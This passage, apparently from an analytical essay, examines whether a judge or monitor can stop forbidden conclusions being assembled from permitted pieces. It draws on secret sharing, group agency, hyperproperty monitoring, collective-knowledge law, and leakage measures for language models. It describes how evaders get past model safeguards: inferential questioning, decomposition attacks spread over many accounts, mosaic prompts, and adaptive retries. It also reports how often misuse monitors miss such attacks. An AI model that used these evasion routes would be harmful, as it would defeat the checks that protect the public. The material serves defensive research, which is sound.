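Multiplication is harder because when members multiply their shares, the results lie on a polynomial of twice the degree, so recovering the product takes more people. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, added a step in which the members exchange further random shares to reduce the degree to its original value. As with homomorphic encryption, addition and multiplication are enough for any computation of fixed size.

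The table shows the largest number of members that can collude without learning more than their own inputs and results reveal. The last column gives the limit when the protocol must also stop them from disrupting the computation.

| | Colluders follow the protocol and pool what they see | Colluders may cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels, no limit on computing power | fewer than half | fewer than a third |
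| Limited computing power, cryptographic assumptions | any number | fewer than half |

Ben-Or and colleagues proved the first row and showed that its limits are the best possible for functions in general. The second row is their summary of earlier work by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Wigderson.

The case of two people shows why the first row needs an honest majority. Alice and Bob each have a bit and want to know whether at least one of the bits is 1. If Alice's bit is 1, she already knows the answer, so the conversation must look the same to her whether Bob has 0 or 1. The same goes for Bob. Any conversation that can occur when both have 1 must therefore also be possible when only Alice has 1, and when only Bob does. Each of them could then send the same messages with a 0, so the same conversation could occur when both have 0, and the answer would sometimes be wrong. Cryptography lets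 them solve the problem because the conversation may contain information that neither has the computing power to extract.

Goldwasser and Levin's method works even when most members of a group cheat. It relies on oblivious transfer, in which a receiver gets one of a sender's two messages and the sender doesn't find out which. Lindell explains that some protocols of this kind give up fairness, so a cheater may get the result while the honest members don't.

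Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol use such a protocol to derive f from a and b. Every intermediate step exists only as shares. A judge who reads Carol's entire history will find only random-looking numbers, and Carol couldn't tell the judge anything more. I would say nobody in the group has thought f at this point, though any two of them could quickly find it out.

The members could also hide the program from the judge. They have to agree on which function to compute, and if that function were a program for designing weapons, the judge could see it and be suspicious whatever numbers went into it. But they could agree only on a general procedure for running programs, which reveals very little, and make the weapons program a private input.

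The judge can still detect f if the group reveals it to one of its members, since that person's history then contains it. But the group may be able to use a result without revealing it to any member. Shamir describes a company in which any three executives can sign a cheque by inserting their cards into a machine. The machine reconstructs the company's secret signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key, so the company uses the key every day without any executive knowing it.

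### Conclusions that no member accepts

Committees divide up their reasoning without cryptography. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes three worker-owners deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
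|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no |
| B | no | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the workers vote directly on whether to give up the pay rise, they keep it. If the chair instead takes a vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, each premise passes by two votes to one and the group gives up the rise, although all three members think it shouldn't.

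Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. In 2002, he and Christian List proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No voting rule can accept every combination of consistent opinions, give all members equal weight, decide each question by the same method using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

A group can avoid the problem by leaving some questions unanswered. If it faces four connected questions, it can adopt an answer only when more than three quarters of its members share it. Fewer than a quarter then disagree with any one adopted answer, so at least one member must agree with all of them. Any combination of views the group holds is therefore also held by some member, and a judge who tests the members one by one will find it. With only three members, "more than three quarters" means everyone. The workers would reject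 the sacrifice and have no view on any of the premises. Pettit dismisses unanimity because groups that required it couldn't settle many pressing questions.

Whether a thought predicate applies to the workers depends on its wording. All three have considered the sacrifice and rejected it, so they all break a rule against considering it but not a rule against accepting it. A group can also commit itself to something that none of its members has considered. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. By September these two decisions rule out more spending on anything else, whether or not any member noticed this at the time.

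Whether the group itself believes it should give up the rise depends on what a group's beliefs are. Anthony Quinton held that to speak of a group's beliefs is just to speak of the beliefs of all or most of its members. On that view, the workers' group believes it should keep the rise, which makes it hard to explain why it then spends the money on protection. Pettit argues that something has a mind of its own if it forms beliefs, keeps them over time and revises them in a reasonably rational way. A group that lets its earlier judgments dictate its later ones does this, and its judgments can differ from those of every member. He concedes that such a mind is unusual, since it has no perception or memory of its own and forms views only on the matters its members came together to deal with. It couldn't exist without the members, but he still counts it as a further subject alongside them.

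One reply is that the dilemma tells us about voting procedures but not about minds. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of Pettit's argument, which found no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. The paper concludes that the dilemma concerns institutional design.

Members may also vote insincerely. If A foresees the result, A can falsely vote that the danger isn't serious. That premise then loses by two votes to one, and the group keeps the rise. All three wanted this, so nobody has a reason to object. The most striking cases, in which the group overrules every member, may therefore be the least likely to last once members understand the procedure. This weakens the argument for group minds, but only where members care more about the conclusion than about answering honestly on the premises.

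A judge often doesn't need to answer the philosophical question. The committee's minutes contain the premises and the conclusion, and somebody, probably the chair, drew the inference. A rule against deriving f can apply to the chair even if the chair doesn't believe f. In a multiparty computation, there may be no single participant who draws the inference.

### Rules about several histories at once

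"These people could not put the design together from what each has worked out" is a hyperproperty, since it concerns a set of histories taken together. In the a, b, f example, the rule for a group might be

for all histories π and π′ in the group: not (a is in π and b is in π′)

A monitor that sees only Alice's history can't enforce this rule without blocking too much, because its decision about *a* can't depend on whether Bob has *b*. A judge without memory had the same problem with separate requests.

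A judge who sees everyone's history can enforce this rule by keeping a joint record and refusing whichever piece would complete the pair. But if the group is the whole population, the first person to learn a makes b unavailable to everybody, so the judge needs to know who will pool their answers. A refusal also lets Bob infer that somebody else already has a.

Other rules are hard to check even for a judge who sees all the histories. Suppose a research institute has the rule "for every attack that someone works out, someone works out a defence". If an attack has no defence yet, the judge can't report a violation, because someone might find one later. If every attack so far has a defence, the judge still can't declare the rule satisfied, because the next attack might not have one. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) explain in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed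 Traces* that rules of the form "for every run there is another run" generally have this problem, unless the monitor checking them knows more about the system. Their example is a secrecy rule under which every run must look, from outside, like some run that started in a public state.

Their solution is to give the monitor a generator, a function that constructs every run that could possibly fill the gap, perhaps along with some that couldn't. At the institute, this would be a list that includes every defence anyone there could come up with. If nothing on the list stops a given attack, the judge can report a violation immediately. The method is sound only if the list is complete, which is hard to ensure in a field where people keep inventing new defences.

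Enforcing a rule is harder than detecting a violation. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) study mechanisms that correct a system's output instead of halting it, since halting can itself reveal private information. They consider only "for all runs" rules. When a known number of runs take place side by side, they treat enforcement as a game against any possible inputs, and their mechanism intervenes as soon as the system would otherwise reach a position where it could no longer guarantee compliance.

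If runs come one after another with no limit on their number, enforcement is undecidable in general. A finished run can't be changed, so the mechanism must account for all possible later runs when it chooses each output. Coenen and colleagues give algorithms for safety properties, and for a weaker guarantee that covers only the rest of the current run. A committee of five known members working at the same time resembles the easier case, while a public website whose visitors come and go resembles the harder one.

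### Adding up what employees know

Courts dealt with divided knowledge long before computer scientists named hyperproperties. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than that amount in cash. The bank argued that the rule didn't clearly cover this use of several cheques, but the court counted each withdrawal as one transaction because the cash had changed hands in a single transfer.

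To convict the bank of a felony, the jury had to find that the bank knew about its duty to report and wilfully ignored it. The trial judge said the jury could combine what different employees knew. Under this collective knowledge doctrine, if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it.

The bank objected that the instruction let the jury convict it for having poor internal communications. It argued that a company doesn't know something just because one department has half the information and another has the other half. The appeals court called the instruction "entirely appropriate". It reasoned that companies divide their operations into small parts, and that they shouldn't be able to plead innocence because no single employee had all the information.

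The case is weak evidence that knowledge scattered among employees is enough for a conviction, even though the jury convicted the bank and acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately didn't file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The judge had also told the jury that the bank knew whatever any one employee knew in the course of their work. The jury may therefore not have needed to combine what different employees knew.

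I think the bank had a point about the word "know". If Alice and Bob work for the same firm and each hold one share of a secret, the firm can learn the secret by asking them to talk, but until then nobody there can act on it. The doctrine makes more sense as a duty on companies to combine what their employees know. This has an advantage over testing shares, because a court can order both employees to produce what they have, even if each share is meaningless alone.

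The doctrine would help less with the three workers, because they disagree. A court can safely combine facts that different people know, since facts can't contradict each other, but combining the workers' opinions produces both "the danger is serious" and "the danger is not serious".

Adding up different people's knowledge would also make a thought predicate far too broad. For many forbidden conclusions, somebody at a large university probably knows a and somebody else knows b, even if the two have never met. To convict the bank, the jury had to find more than knowledge: either an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. A university whose chemists and engineers never shared what they knew would be acquitted under that second requirement, but so would a group of evaders who had no common employer and kept no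 records, unless the judge could show that they were working together.

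## Measuring what permitted answers reveal

The judges so far have given one of two verdicts, permitted or forbidden. This works for a conclusion that someone either can or can't derive, but evidence often only makes a conclusion more likely. Someone who wants to know which of ten designs works might rule out five, then three more, without reading an answer that names the right one. To notice this progress, a judge has to measure how far the answers have narrowed the options.

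Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to do this for language models. Suppose an evader wants the answer to a forbidden question and asks the model other questions instead. If p_before is the evader's confidence in the forbidden answer before reading the model's replies, and p_after is the confidence afterwards, then

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

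With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The logarithm alone would measure how many times larger the confidence has become. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would both count as 2.20 nats, although the second evader's confidence is still below 1%. Multiplying by p_after gives about 1.98 nats for the first rise and 0.02 for the second.

This correction can make early progress look trivial. Suppose three replies each multiply the evader's confidence by nine, from 0.001 to 0.009, then 0.081, then 0.729. Measured one at a time, the replies leak 0.02, 0.18 and 1.60 nats, or 1.80 in total, but measured from start to finish they leak 4.81. A judge therefore has to compare the evader's final confidence with its initial confidence.

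### Two kinds of adversary

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two things an evader might want. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output, such as a text that begins by agreeing to explain tax evasion. Anyone with the list of forbidden outputs can check whether the attempt succeeded. An inferential adversary wants information and is willing to work it out from replies that are all permitted.

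Most jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, belong to the first kind. Even if the user disguises the request or builds up to it over a long conversation, the result is still forbidden text that an output filter might catch. A model that resists every jailbreak could still be very useful to an inferential adversary. Glukhov and colleagues found, in tests on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, that an inferential approach generally extracted more than a standard jailbreak and triggered the filters less often.

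The measure also accounts for what the evader already knows. If an evader was already 95% sure of the answer, even a complete reply leaks only 0.05 nats. A filter that looks for forbidden outputs treats that reply the same way no matter who receives it.

### A budget for leakage

A provider has to decide what to release before knowing how an evader will interpret it, so Glukhov and colleagues bound the expected leakage, which is an average over the replies the model might give. A mechanism provides information censorship with a budget of ε over k replies if the expected leakage is at most ε for every choice of k questions and every evader in a specified collection. These evaders differ in their priors, meaning what they believe at the start.

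This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits only the average leakage. Suppose an evader thinks the forbidden answer has a 10% chance of being right, and a reply settles whether it is. By the evader's estimate, there is a 10% chance that the reply confirms the answer, which leaks 2.30 nats, and a 90% chance that it rules the answer out, which leaks nothing. The expected leakage is 0.23 nats. For an evader who starts at 1%, it is only 0.046 nats.

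If the budget is 0.1 and every evader in the collection initially gives the forbidden answer a 1% probability, the provider may reveal that answer outright. The paper's proofs require this way of averaging, in which the evader's beliefs before the reply equal their average beliefs after it. A provider can rule out revealing the answer this way by including better-informed evaders in the collection. The expected leakage about a single forbidden answer is highest, at 0.37 nats, for an evader who initially gives it a probability of about 37%.

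Checking every possible set of k questions is hopeless, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a composition theorem that starts from single replies. If each reply has an expected leakage of at most ε, then

total leakage ≤ kε + Σ I(reply j; earlier replies | forbidden answer)

where the sum runs from the second reply to the last. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Each term in the sum is how much the earlier replies would help someone who already knew the forbidden answer to predict the next one.

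The extra term is zero if the forbidden answer fully determines each reply, or if the replies are independent once the answer is fixed. For example, twenty noisy measurements of the same secret number with independent errors leak at most twenty times as much information as one.

The two shares of a secret bit s, r and s XOR r, show what happens otherwise. Suppose the evader must not learn s, whatever its value. Each share alone leaks nothing, so kε is zero, but together they reveal s, a leak of 0.69 nats. The extra term accounts for the whole leak, since someone who knows s and one share can predict the other with certainty.

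The same happens with the complementary pieces of a mosaic prompt. The theorem remains true, but the provider learns almost nothing from the part that is easy to compute and must know how the pieces fit together to bound the other part.

### Refusing at random

Glukhov and colleagues construct one mechanism that meets the budget. It releases the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty text. The probability is

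t = ε / (the most that one real reply could leak)

or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1. Suppose the total budget is 0.1 nats over 20 replies that add no dependence term. Each reply may then leak 0.005. If one real reply could leak 0.5, t is 0.01, so the model may answer only 1% of the time. (A leak of 0.5 is too much for a single forbidden answer, but a question can have several. With four forbidden designs, each at 10%, a reply that settles everything leaks up to 0.92.)

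An honest user who asks 20 questions under this mechanism has an 82% chance of getting only empty replies. Since an empty reply is useless, the mechanism reduces the model's expected usefulness to 1% of its original level on every question the mechanism covers.

An evader who asks the same question 20 times has an 18% chance of getting at least one real reply. If the model would always give the same reply, the expected leakage is 0.18 × 0.5, or 0.09 nats, just within the budget. But this is an average over evaders, and about 18 in 100 get everything the reply contains while the rest get nothing. This might be acceptable if the harm is small and grows with the number of people who know the answer. The mechanism fails for a weapon that one person could use to kill thousands, because about 18 in 100 evaders would get the design.

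The mechanism also does nothing about the shares. If r and s XOR r were the only replies available, it would release both.

Its guarantee assumes that a refusal reveals nothing. That is reasonable if a coin toss decides whether to refuse, since the toss doesn't depend on the content, but ordinary filters refuse because of the content. If a filter blocks a reply only when it would confirm the evader's guess, the refusal confirms the guess too. According to *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), models that correctly refuse to state a secret in their instructions still reveal something about it through their harmless outputs.

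### What honest users lose

A cleverer mechanism could do better than refusing at random, for example by leaving cookery questions alone. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every mechanism within the budget. They suppose that an honest user wants to learn the answer to some permitted question, and measure usefulness by how much a reply tells the user about it. For any forbidden question, this is at most the sum of

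- ε, the leakage budget
- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if one knew the answer to the forbidden question
- whatever the reply reveals in favour of permitted answers to the forbidden question.

Suppose the user's question has eight equally likely answers, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the forbidden answer would narrow them down to two, which leaves 1 bit. With a budget of 0.1 bits and nothing in the last category, the user can learn at most 1.1 of the 3 bits. If the two questions are unrelated, the limit has no effect. If the forbidden answer would settle the user's question, the user can learn at most 0.1 bits. The provider has to apply the limit for every forbidden question, and the one most closely related to the user's question gives the tightest limit.

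As one would expect, a cook loses nothing under this limit, while a toxicologist whose work overlaps with poisoning may lose nearly everything. But it is only an upper limit, and no theorem guarantees that a mechanism can reach it. It also counts every bit equally, so it can't show whether the 1.1 bits include what the toxicologist needed.

Under the last category, a reply that makes an evader confident in a permitted answer doesn't count as leakage, even if it is very informative. A provider could exploit this by misleading evaders, but it would also mislead honest users who ask the same question.

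*SNEAK* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in practice. In its tests, a language model has to hint at a secret so that an ally understands but an opponent doesn't. Messages that helped the ally more also tended to help the opponent more, and no model consistently combined high usefulness with low leakage. These results depend partly on the models' skill, so better models may improve on them, but the theorem's limit would still apply.

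### The same lesson from databases

People who publish statistics faced this problem much earlier. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) gives the example of an employer who is allowed to ask a health insurer how many employees have a certain condition. Yesterday the number was 416. Today, after one new person joined the firm, it is 417. Neither number reveals much alone, but together they reveal that the new employee has the condition.

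The insurer could add a little random noise and report, say, 420 and then 415. Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003) showed that such noise gives only limited protection. Suppose a database records one secret bit for each of n people, and an attacker can ask how many people in any group have a 1. An attacker who asks about every possible group can work out at least 80% of the bits, even if each reply is wrong by up to 5% of n.

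The attacker picks any list of bits that is consistent with all the replies. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains why such a list must be mostly right. Suppose there are 100 people and each reply is off by at most 5. If a list is wrong about more than 20 people, it must be wrong in the same direction about at least 11 of them. Say it gives those 11 people a 0 when they all have a 1. The attacker has asked about every group, including this one. The true count is 11, so the reply was at least 6. The list implies a count of 0, which would allow a reply of at most 5. The attacker can therefore discard the list without knowing in advance which group would rule it out.

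Asking about every group takes 2ⁿ questions, which is impossible for a large database. Dinur and Nissim's second result shows that random questions are enough if their number is proportional to n, and an ordinary computer can do the calculation. However, the errors must be well below √n, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people. Cohen and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau carried out a large reconstruction of this kind in 2018, which led it to adopt a stricter standard for the 2020 census.

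That standard is differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

With ε = 0.1, changing your record can raise the probability of a given output from 10% to at most about 11%. So anyone who draws a conclusion from the output would have been almost as likely to draw it if your record had been different.

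The guarantee weakens as replies accumulate. By the basic theorem in *Composition Basics*, the values of ε add up, so twenty replies at 0.005 each are together 0.1-differentially private, with no extra term for dependence between the records. Suppose that s and r are two people's records and somebody asks for s XOR r. If r stays fixed, changing s always changes the reply. An exact reply therefore violates differential privacy even before it is combined with another, although it reveals nothing about s to someone who doesn't know r.

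The total also holds when each question depends on earlier replies, and Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, calculated exactly how fast the guarantee weakens in that case. Guarantees that rely on assumptions about what the attacker believes can fail completely when procedures are combined. Steinke and Ullman describe a procedure that accepts a guess at everyone's bits and returns the true list if the guess is slightly better than chance. With 10,000 people and a threshold of 52.5% correct, a random guess has less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, so the procedure looks safe. But if another procedure has published a noisy copy in which each bit is right with probability 55%, the attacker can submit that copy as a guess and will almost certainly get the whole list.

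Information censorship is closer to these weaker guarantees because it depends on the evaders' priors and on an average. Cohen and colleagues mention a database procedure with a flaw similar to that of random refusal. It deletes a random half of the records and computes statistics from the rest. No attacker can reconstruct 75% of the bits, but the procedure may reveal everything about the people whose records it kept.

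Glukhov and colleagues hope that AI safety will go through the same change as privacy research. The lesson about accumulating replies carries over, but the remedy, differential privacy, may not. Differential privacy hides individual records while letting researchers learn general facts, such as whether smoking causes cancer. How to build a weapon is also a general fact, the kind that differential privacy is designed to preserve. Noise is also less useful here, because a statistician can still use a count that is off by 5, but random errors would make an explanation of chemistry useless to everyone, including honest chemists.

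### What the provider has to know in advance

To compute leakage, the provider needs a list of forbidden questions and their forbidden answers. This is easy for a multiple-choice test, and Glukhov and colleagues could read the evader's confidence directly from the probabilities that a language model assigned to the options. For a weapon design, the forbidden answers can't be listed because they include every text that describes a working design, even designs nobody has thought of yet. No one can look up how strongly a human believes in each of them, either.

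The provider also needs the evaders' priors, because the same reply leaks different amounts to different people. Suppose a piece of evidence is nine times as likely if the forbidden answer is right as if it is wrong:

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.09 |

Beginners and experts gain little from a permitted answer, while people who already have a reasonable suspicion gain the most. A provider who can't tell these people apart has to plan for the last group.

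Priors also include connections between facts, such as the rule that a and b give f. If the provider's collection includes an evader who knows this rule and already has a, revealing b uses up the whole budget for everyone. If the collection leaves that evader out, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Database researchers faced the same problem. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor, in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this goal, because of what people may already know. In their example, someone who knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the national average learns her exact height as soon as the average is published, even if she isn't in the database.

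Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds to what others can learn, which is a weaker aim than Dalenius's. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. Differential privacy can limit the extra leakage from a model that has memorized someone's salary, but if job titles predict salaries well, anyone who knows the person's job title can still make a good guess. Limiting only the extra leakage isn't enough for a provider who wants to prevent harm, because a weapon is just as dangerous if its builder got half the design from a library.

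The budget covers a fixed number of replies. In the example above, it was 0.1 nats for 20 replies to one evader. If that evader opens 20 accounts and asks 20 questions from each, the bound rises to 2 nats, which is more than the total that could leak about the four forbidden designs. The chance of getting at least one real reply rises from 18% to 98%.

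## Linking the pieces to one reasoner

An evader who opens twenty accounts gets twenty leakage budgets, because the provider doesn't know that the accounts belong to the same party. Any judge who looks at several pieces at once has this problem. If a user requests a from one account and b from another, the judge has to decide whether to consider them together, and nothing in a or b settles that. Linkage, the knowledge of which pieces the same party will combine, has to come from a source other than the pieces themselves.

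Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, measured how much linkage helps. They used programming tasks that language models refuse when asked to do the whole task, but that can be split into parts harmless users also request. The table compares three judges that identify perfectly which part each request provides and differ only in whose answers they add up.

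| The judge keeps one record for... | Evader's success | Harmless requests for the same parts that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| each account | 100% | 0% |
| everybody together | 0% | 22.34% |
| each party that pools its answers | 0% | 0% |

Keeping a separate record for each account fails because the evader uses a new account for every request. A single record for all accounts stops the evader but also blocks more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The judge in the last row avoids both problems only because the researchers told it who would pool their answers, and a real provider can't see that.

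### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose again that one account asks for a and another asks for b. Both accounts might belong to an evader who goes on to derive f, or they might belong to two strangers who never meet. Sun and colleagues prove that a judge who sees only the requests cannot tell these two cases apart.

The proof keeps everything the judge can see the same in both worlds, including the wording, order and timing of the requests and any known connections between accounts. Any coin tosses the judge uses also come out the same. The judge therefore gives the same first verdict in both worlds, and since it still has the same information in each, every later verdict is the same too. If it allows both requests, someone obtains f in one world and nobody does in the other. A judge that refuses everything prevents f in both worlds, but it still can't distinguish them.

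More computing power doesn't help here, and neither does anything the provider calculates from the requests, such as a draft answer or a reading of the model's internal activity, because the result is the same in both worlds. These signals can help a judge recognise what a request provides, but they don't show where the answer will go. Unlike a judge facing a cipher, this one may understand every request perfectly and still be unable to tell the two worlds apart.

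The proof shows that both worlds are possible but not that they are equally likely, so a good guess can still be made. If three new accounts ask within an hour for three parts of the same unusual tool, one person is probably behind them. Sun and colleagues' model allows for such clues. How much they help depends on how often harmless requests show the same pattern.

### What it costs to block without linkage

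If no useful clues distinguish the evader's request for a piece from harmless requests for it, the judge can still stop the evader by blocking some requests of both kinds. Sun and colleagues calculate how many harmless requests are blocked as a result.

Suppose that for each request the evader makes for a piece, c harmless people request the same piece. The evader's request is equally likely to be any of the c + 1, so a judge that blocks it with probability r also blocks c × r harmless requests on average. With c = 4 and r = 0.5, the judge blocks an average of two harmless requests.

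To stop a task, the judge only has to keep one of its pieces from the evader. The judge blocks the fewest harmless requests by choosing the piece that has the fewest, d. Dividing the blocking among several pieces doesn't reduce the number of harmless requests blocked, because the chance of stopping the task is at most the sum of the chances of blocking each piece. Stopping the task with probability r therefore means blocking at least d × r harmless requests on average.

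Now add up d over all the tasks and call the total D. This is the fewest harmless requests that the judge must block to stop every task with certainty. Let B be the number it is willing to block on average. To stop every task with probability r, it needs B to be at least D × r, so r can't be more than B/D, and at best

evader's success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

A judge can reach this limit by tossing a single weighted coin that comes up heads with probability B/D. The judge blocks every request for the cheapest piece of every task if the coin lands heads, and blocks nothing if it lands tails. If the judge instead tossed a separate fair coin for each of 91 tasks, an evader who would settle for any task would almost certainly find at least one unblocked.

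The paper's balanced case has 91 tasks, which together need 365 different pieces, and one harmless request for each piece. D is then 91, so full protection blocks 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 24.93%. If a provider will block only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and the evader succeeds about 96% of the time (1 − 3.65/91).

These figures allow the evader one attempt at each piece. If five are allowed, the judge has to block all five, and it then also blocks harmless users who try five times. Sun and colleagues derive a second formula for this case:

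evader's success = max(0, 1 − β / (d′ × (R − (R − 1)β)))

Here β is the share of harmless requests that the judge blocks, R is the number of attempts, and d′ is D as a share of all harmless requests before any retries (91/365 in the balanced case).

| Harmless requests blocked | Success with one attempt | Success with up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.0% | 99.2% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 95.8% |
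| 10% | 59.9% | 91.3% |
| 24.93% | 0% | 75.0% |
| 62.4% | 0% | 0% |

The rise from 96% to 99% depends on how the provider counts its mistakes. Under the formula, a harmless user who is refused five times counts as five blocked requests. If the provider instead accepts that 1% of harmless users will never get an answer, the evader's success stays at 96% however many attempts are allowed. The formula also assumes that harmless users are as persistent as the evader. If most of them gave up after one refusal, a fifth attempt would be evidence that the user is an evader.

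Retries create another problem for real judges, because the evader learns from refusals which requests get through, while the judge doesn't learn whether it refused the right person. In the paper's simulations, an evader using a standard learning algorithm, with feedback only on whether its own requests passed, succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an evader that never adapted. One of the tested filters stopped every task on the first attempt while staying within the limits on harmless requests, but after a single retry the evader succeeded in almost 99% of cases.

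### When protection is cheap

D depends only on the piece of each task that the fewest harmless people want. If no harmless person asks for that piece, the judge can block it without refusing any of them. Fewer harmless people are also refused when several tasks need the same piece, because one block then stops them all. Tasks made entirely of popular pieces are the hardest to handle, because blocking any piece refuses many harmless people.

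The judge can also stop the evader while blocking few harmless requests if harmless users are recognisable. Suppose the harmless requests for a piece always come from the same established group, such as one company's engineers, while the evader's request comes from a new account. The judge can block the first request from any new group and allow the later ones. With the paper's 11,393 harmless requests, this stops the evader on every task and blocks about 0.80% of the harmless requests, or one per task. If every harmless user also arrives through a new account, full protection requires blocking 17.54% of them.

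Sun and colleagues also sampled 1,800 groupings between these extremes. When at most 1% of harmless requests could be blocked, the evader's median success rate in one set of samples was 80%, and the middle 90% of those samples ranged from about 36% to 91%. So partial recognition of harmless users often helps, but not enough to rely on.

The protection weakens when the evader can retry. In the most favourable grouping, a 1% limit leaves the evader a 37% chance of success with two attempts and a 92% chance with sixteen, again counting every refusal separately. Blocking newcomers works only as long as the evader looks like one. It also blocks honest newcomers, which matters more for a public service than for one with a few business customers.

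No one knows how often real traffic resembles the easy or the hard case. Public records of conversations don't show who pooled answers with whom, so Sun and colleagues wrote harmless requests for the same pieces and rotated which request counted as the evader's. This guarantees that wording can't identify the evader, so the experiments show what follows if evaders are indistinguishable from harmless users, but they don't show that this is true of real evaders.

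### Monitors that remember

Most existing monitors avoid the problem by assuming the pieces are already linked to one reasoner. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark for such monitors, lets the defender follow each user under a stable account. In its tests, the divided questions were much harder to distinguish from harmless ones than ordinary jailbreaks were.

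Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, built a monitor that keeps an inventory of the capabilities each user has obtained from the assistant. Experts first list the capabilities that make up each kind of attack. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks the listed capabilities they gave the user. The monitor never removes a mark, so harmless sessions don't dilute the evidence. It raises an alarm when the inventory includes a set fraction of the capabilities for any attack. This is close to the record a judge needs for the closure test, except that a person has to write out the dangerous combinations.

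On 336 test cases, a monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. Magnet's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were right, was 84.0%, compared with 61.0% for the separate-session monitor. Another monitor that kept only each user's 20 most suspicious messages had an F1 score of 81.8%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions at all. The harmless test cases were ordinary chatbot conversations and failed attacks. Few ordinary users collect the parts of an attack, so the test doesn't show how Magnet would treat someone who does so for legitimate work, such as a web developer who builds login pages and automatic emails. Isak and Dressman also assume that the attacker uses only one account.

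Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* and try to infer from content which requests are linked. Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model assesses whether the most suspicious ones together form an attack. About 99% of traffic never reaches this step, so most users notice no delay.

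| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | with clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | one conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | with clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | one conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

This is a real improvement, and it doesn't contradict the two-worlds result, because parts of the same attack tend to resemble each other and so give the monitor clues. But the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at 100 to one, a refusal rate of 1.47% means about 400 refusals among 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. An attack also counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests, though one refusal may not stop it. Brown and colleagues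 conclude that their monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem.

Sun and colleagues tested a version of this design on their own data. It stopped no attacks when they limited it to blocking 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Their version used a small language model to read the clusters, which may account for part of the difference. The harmless users in their test also asked for exactly the pieces the evader needed, whereas Brown and colleagues drew most of their harmless traffic from ordinary coding and web tasks.

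A monitor that links the pieces can still intervene at the wrong time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on conversations in which all the pieces appear together. The best kind judges what the AI agent is doing as well as what people say to it. Given one harmful and one harmless conversation, it would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. But no configuration was good at raising its first alarm between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. Some alarms came too late to prevent anything, and others came before there was any reason to stop the user.

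### Proving something about a whole history

Monitors like these have to read everyone's conversations. A compliance proof would avoid this, but it would have to cover a history that keeps growing.

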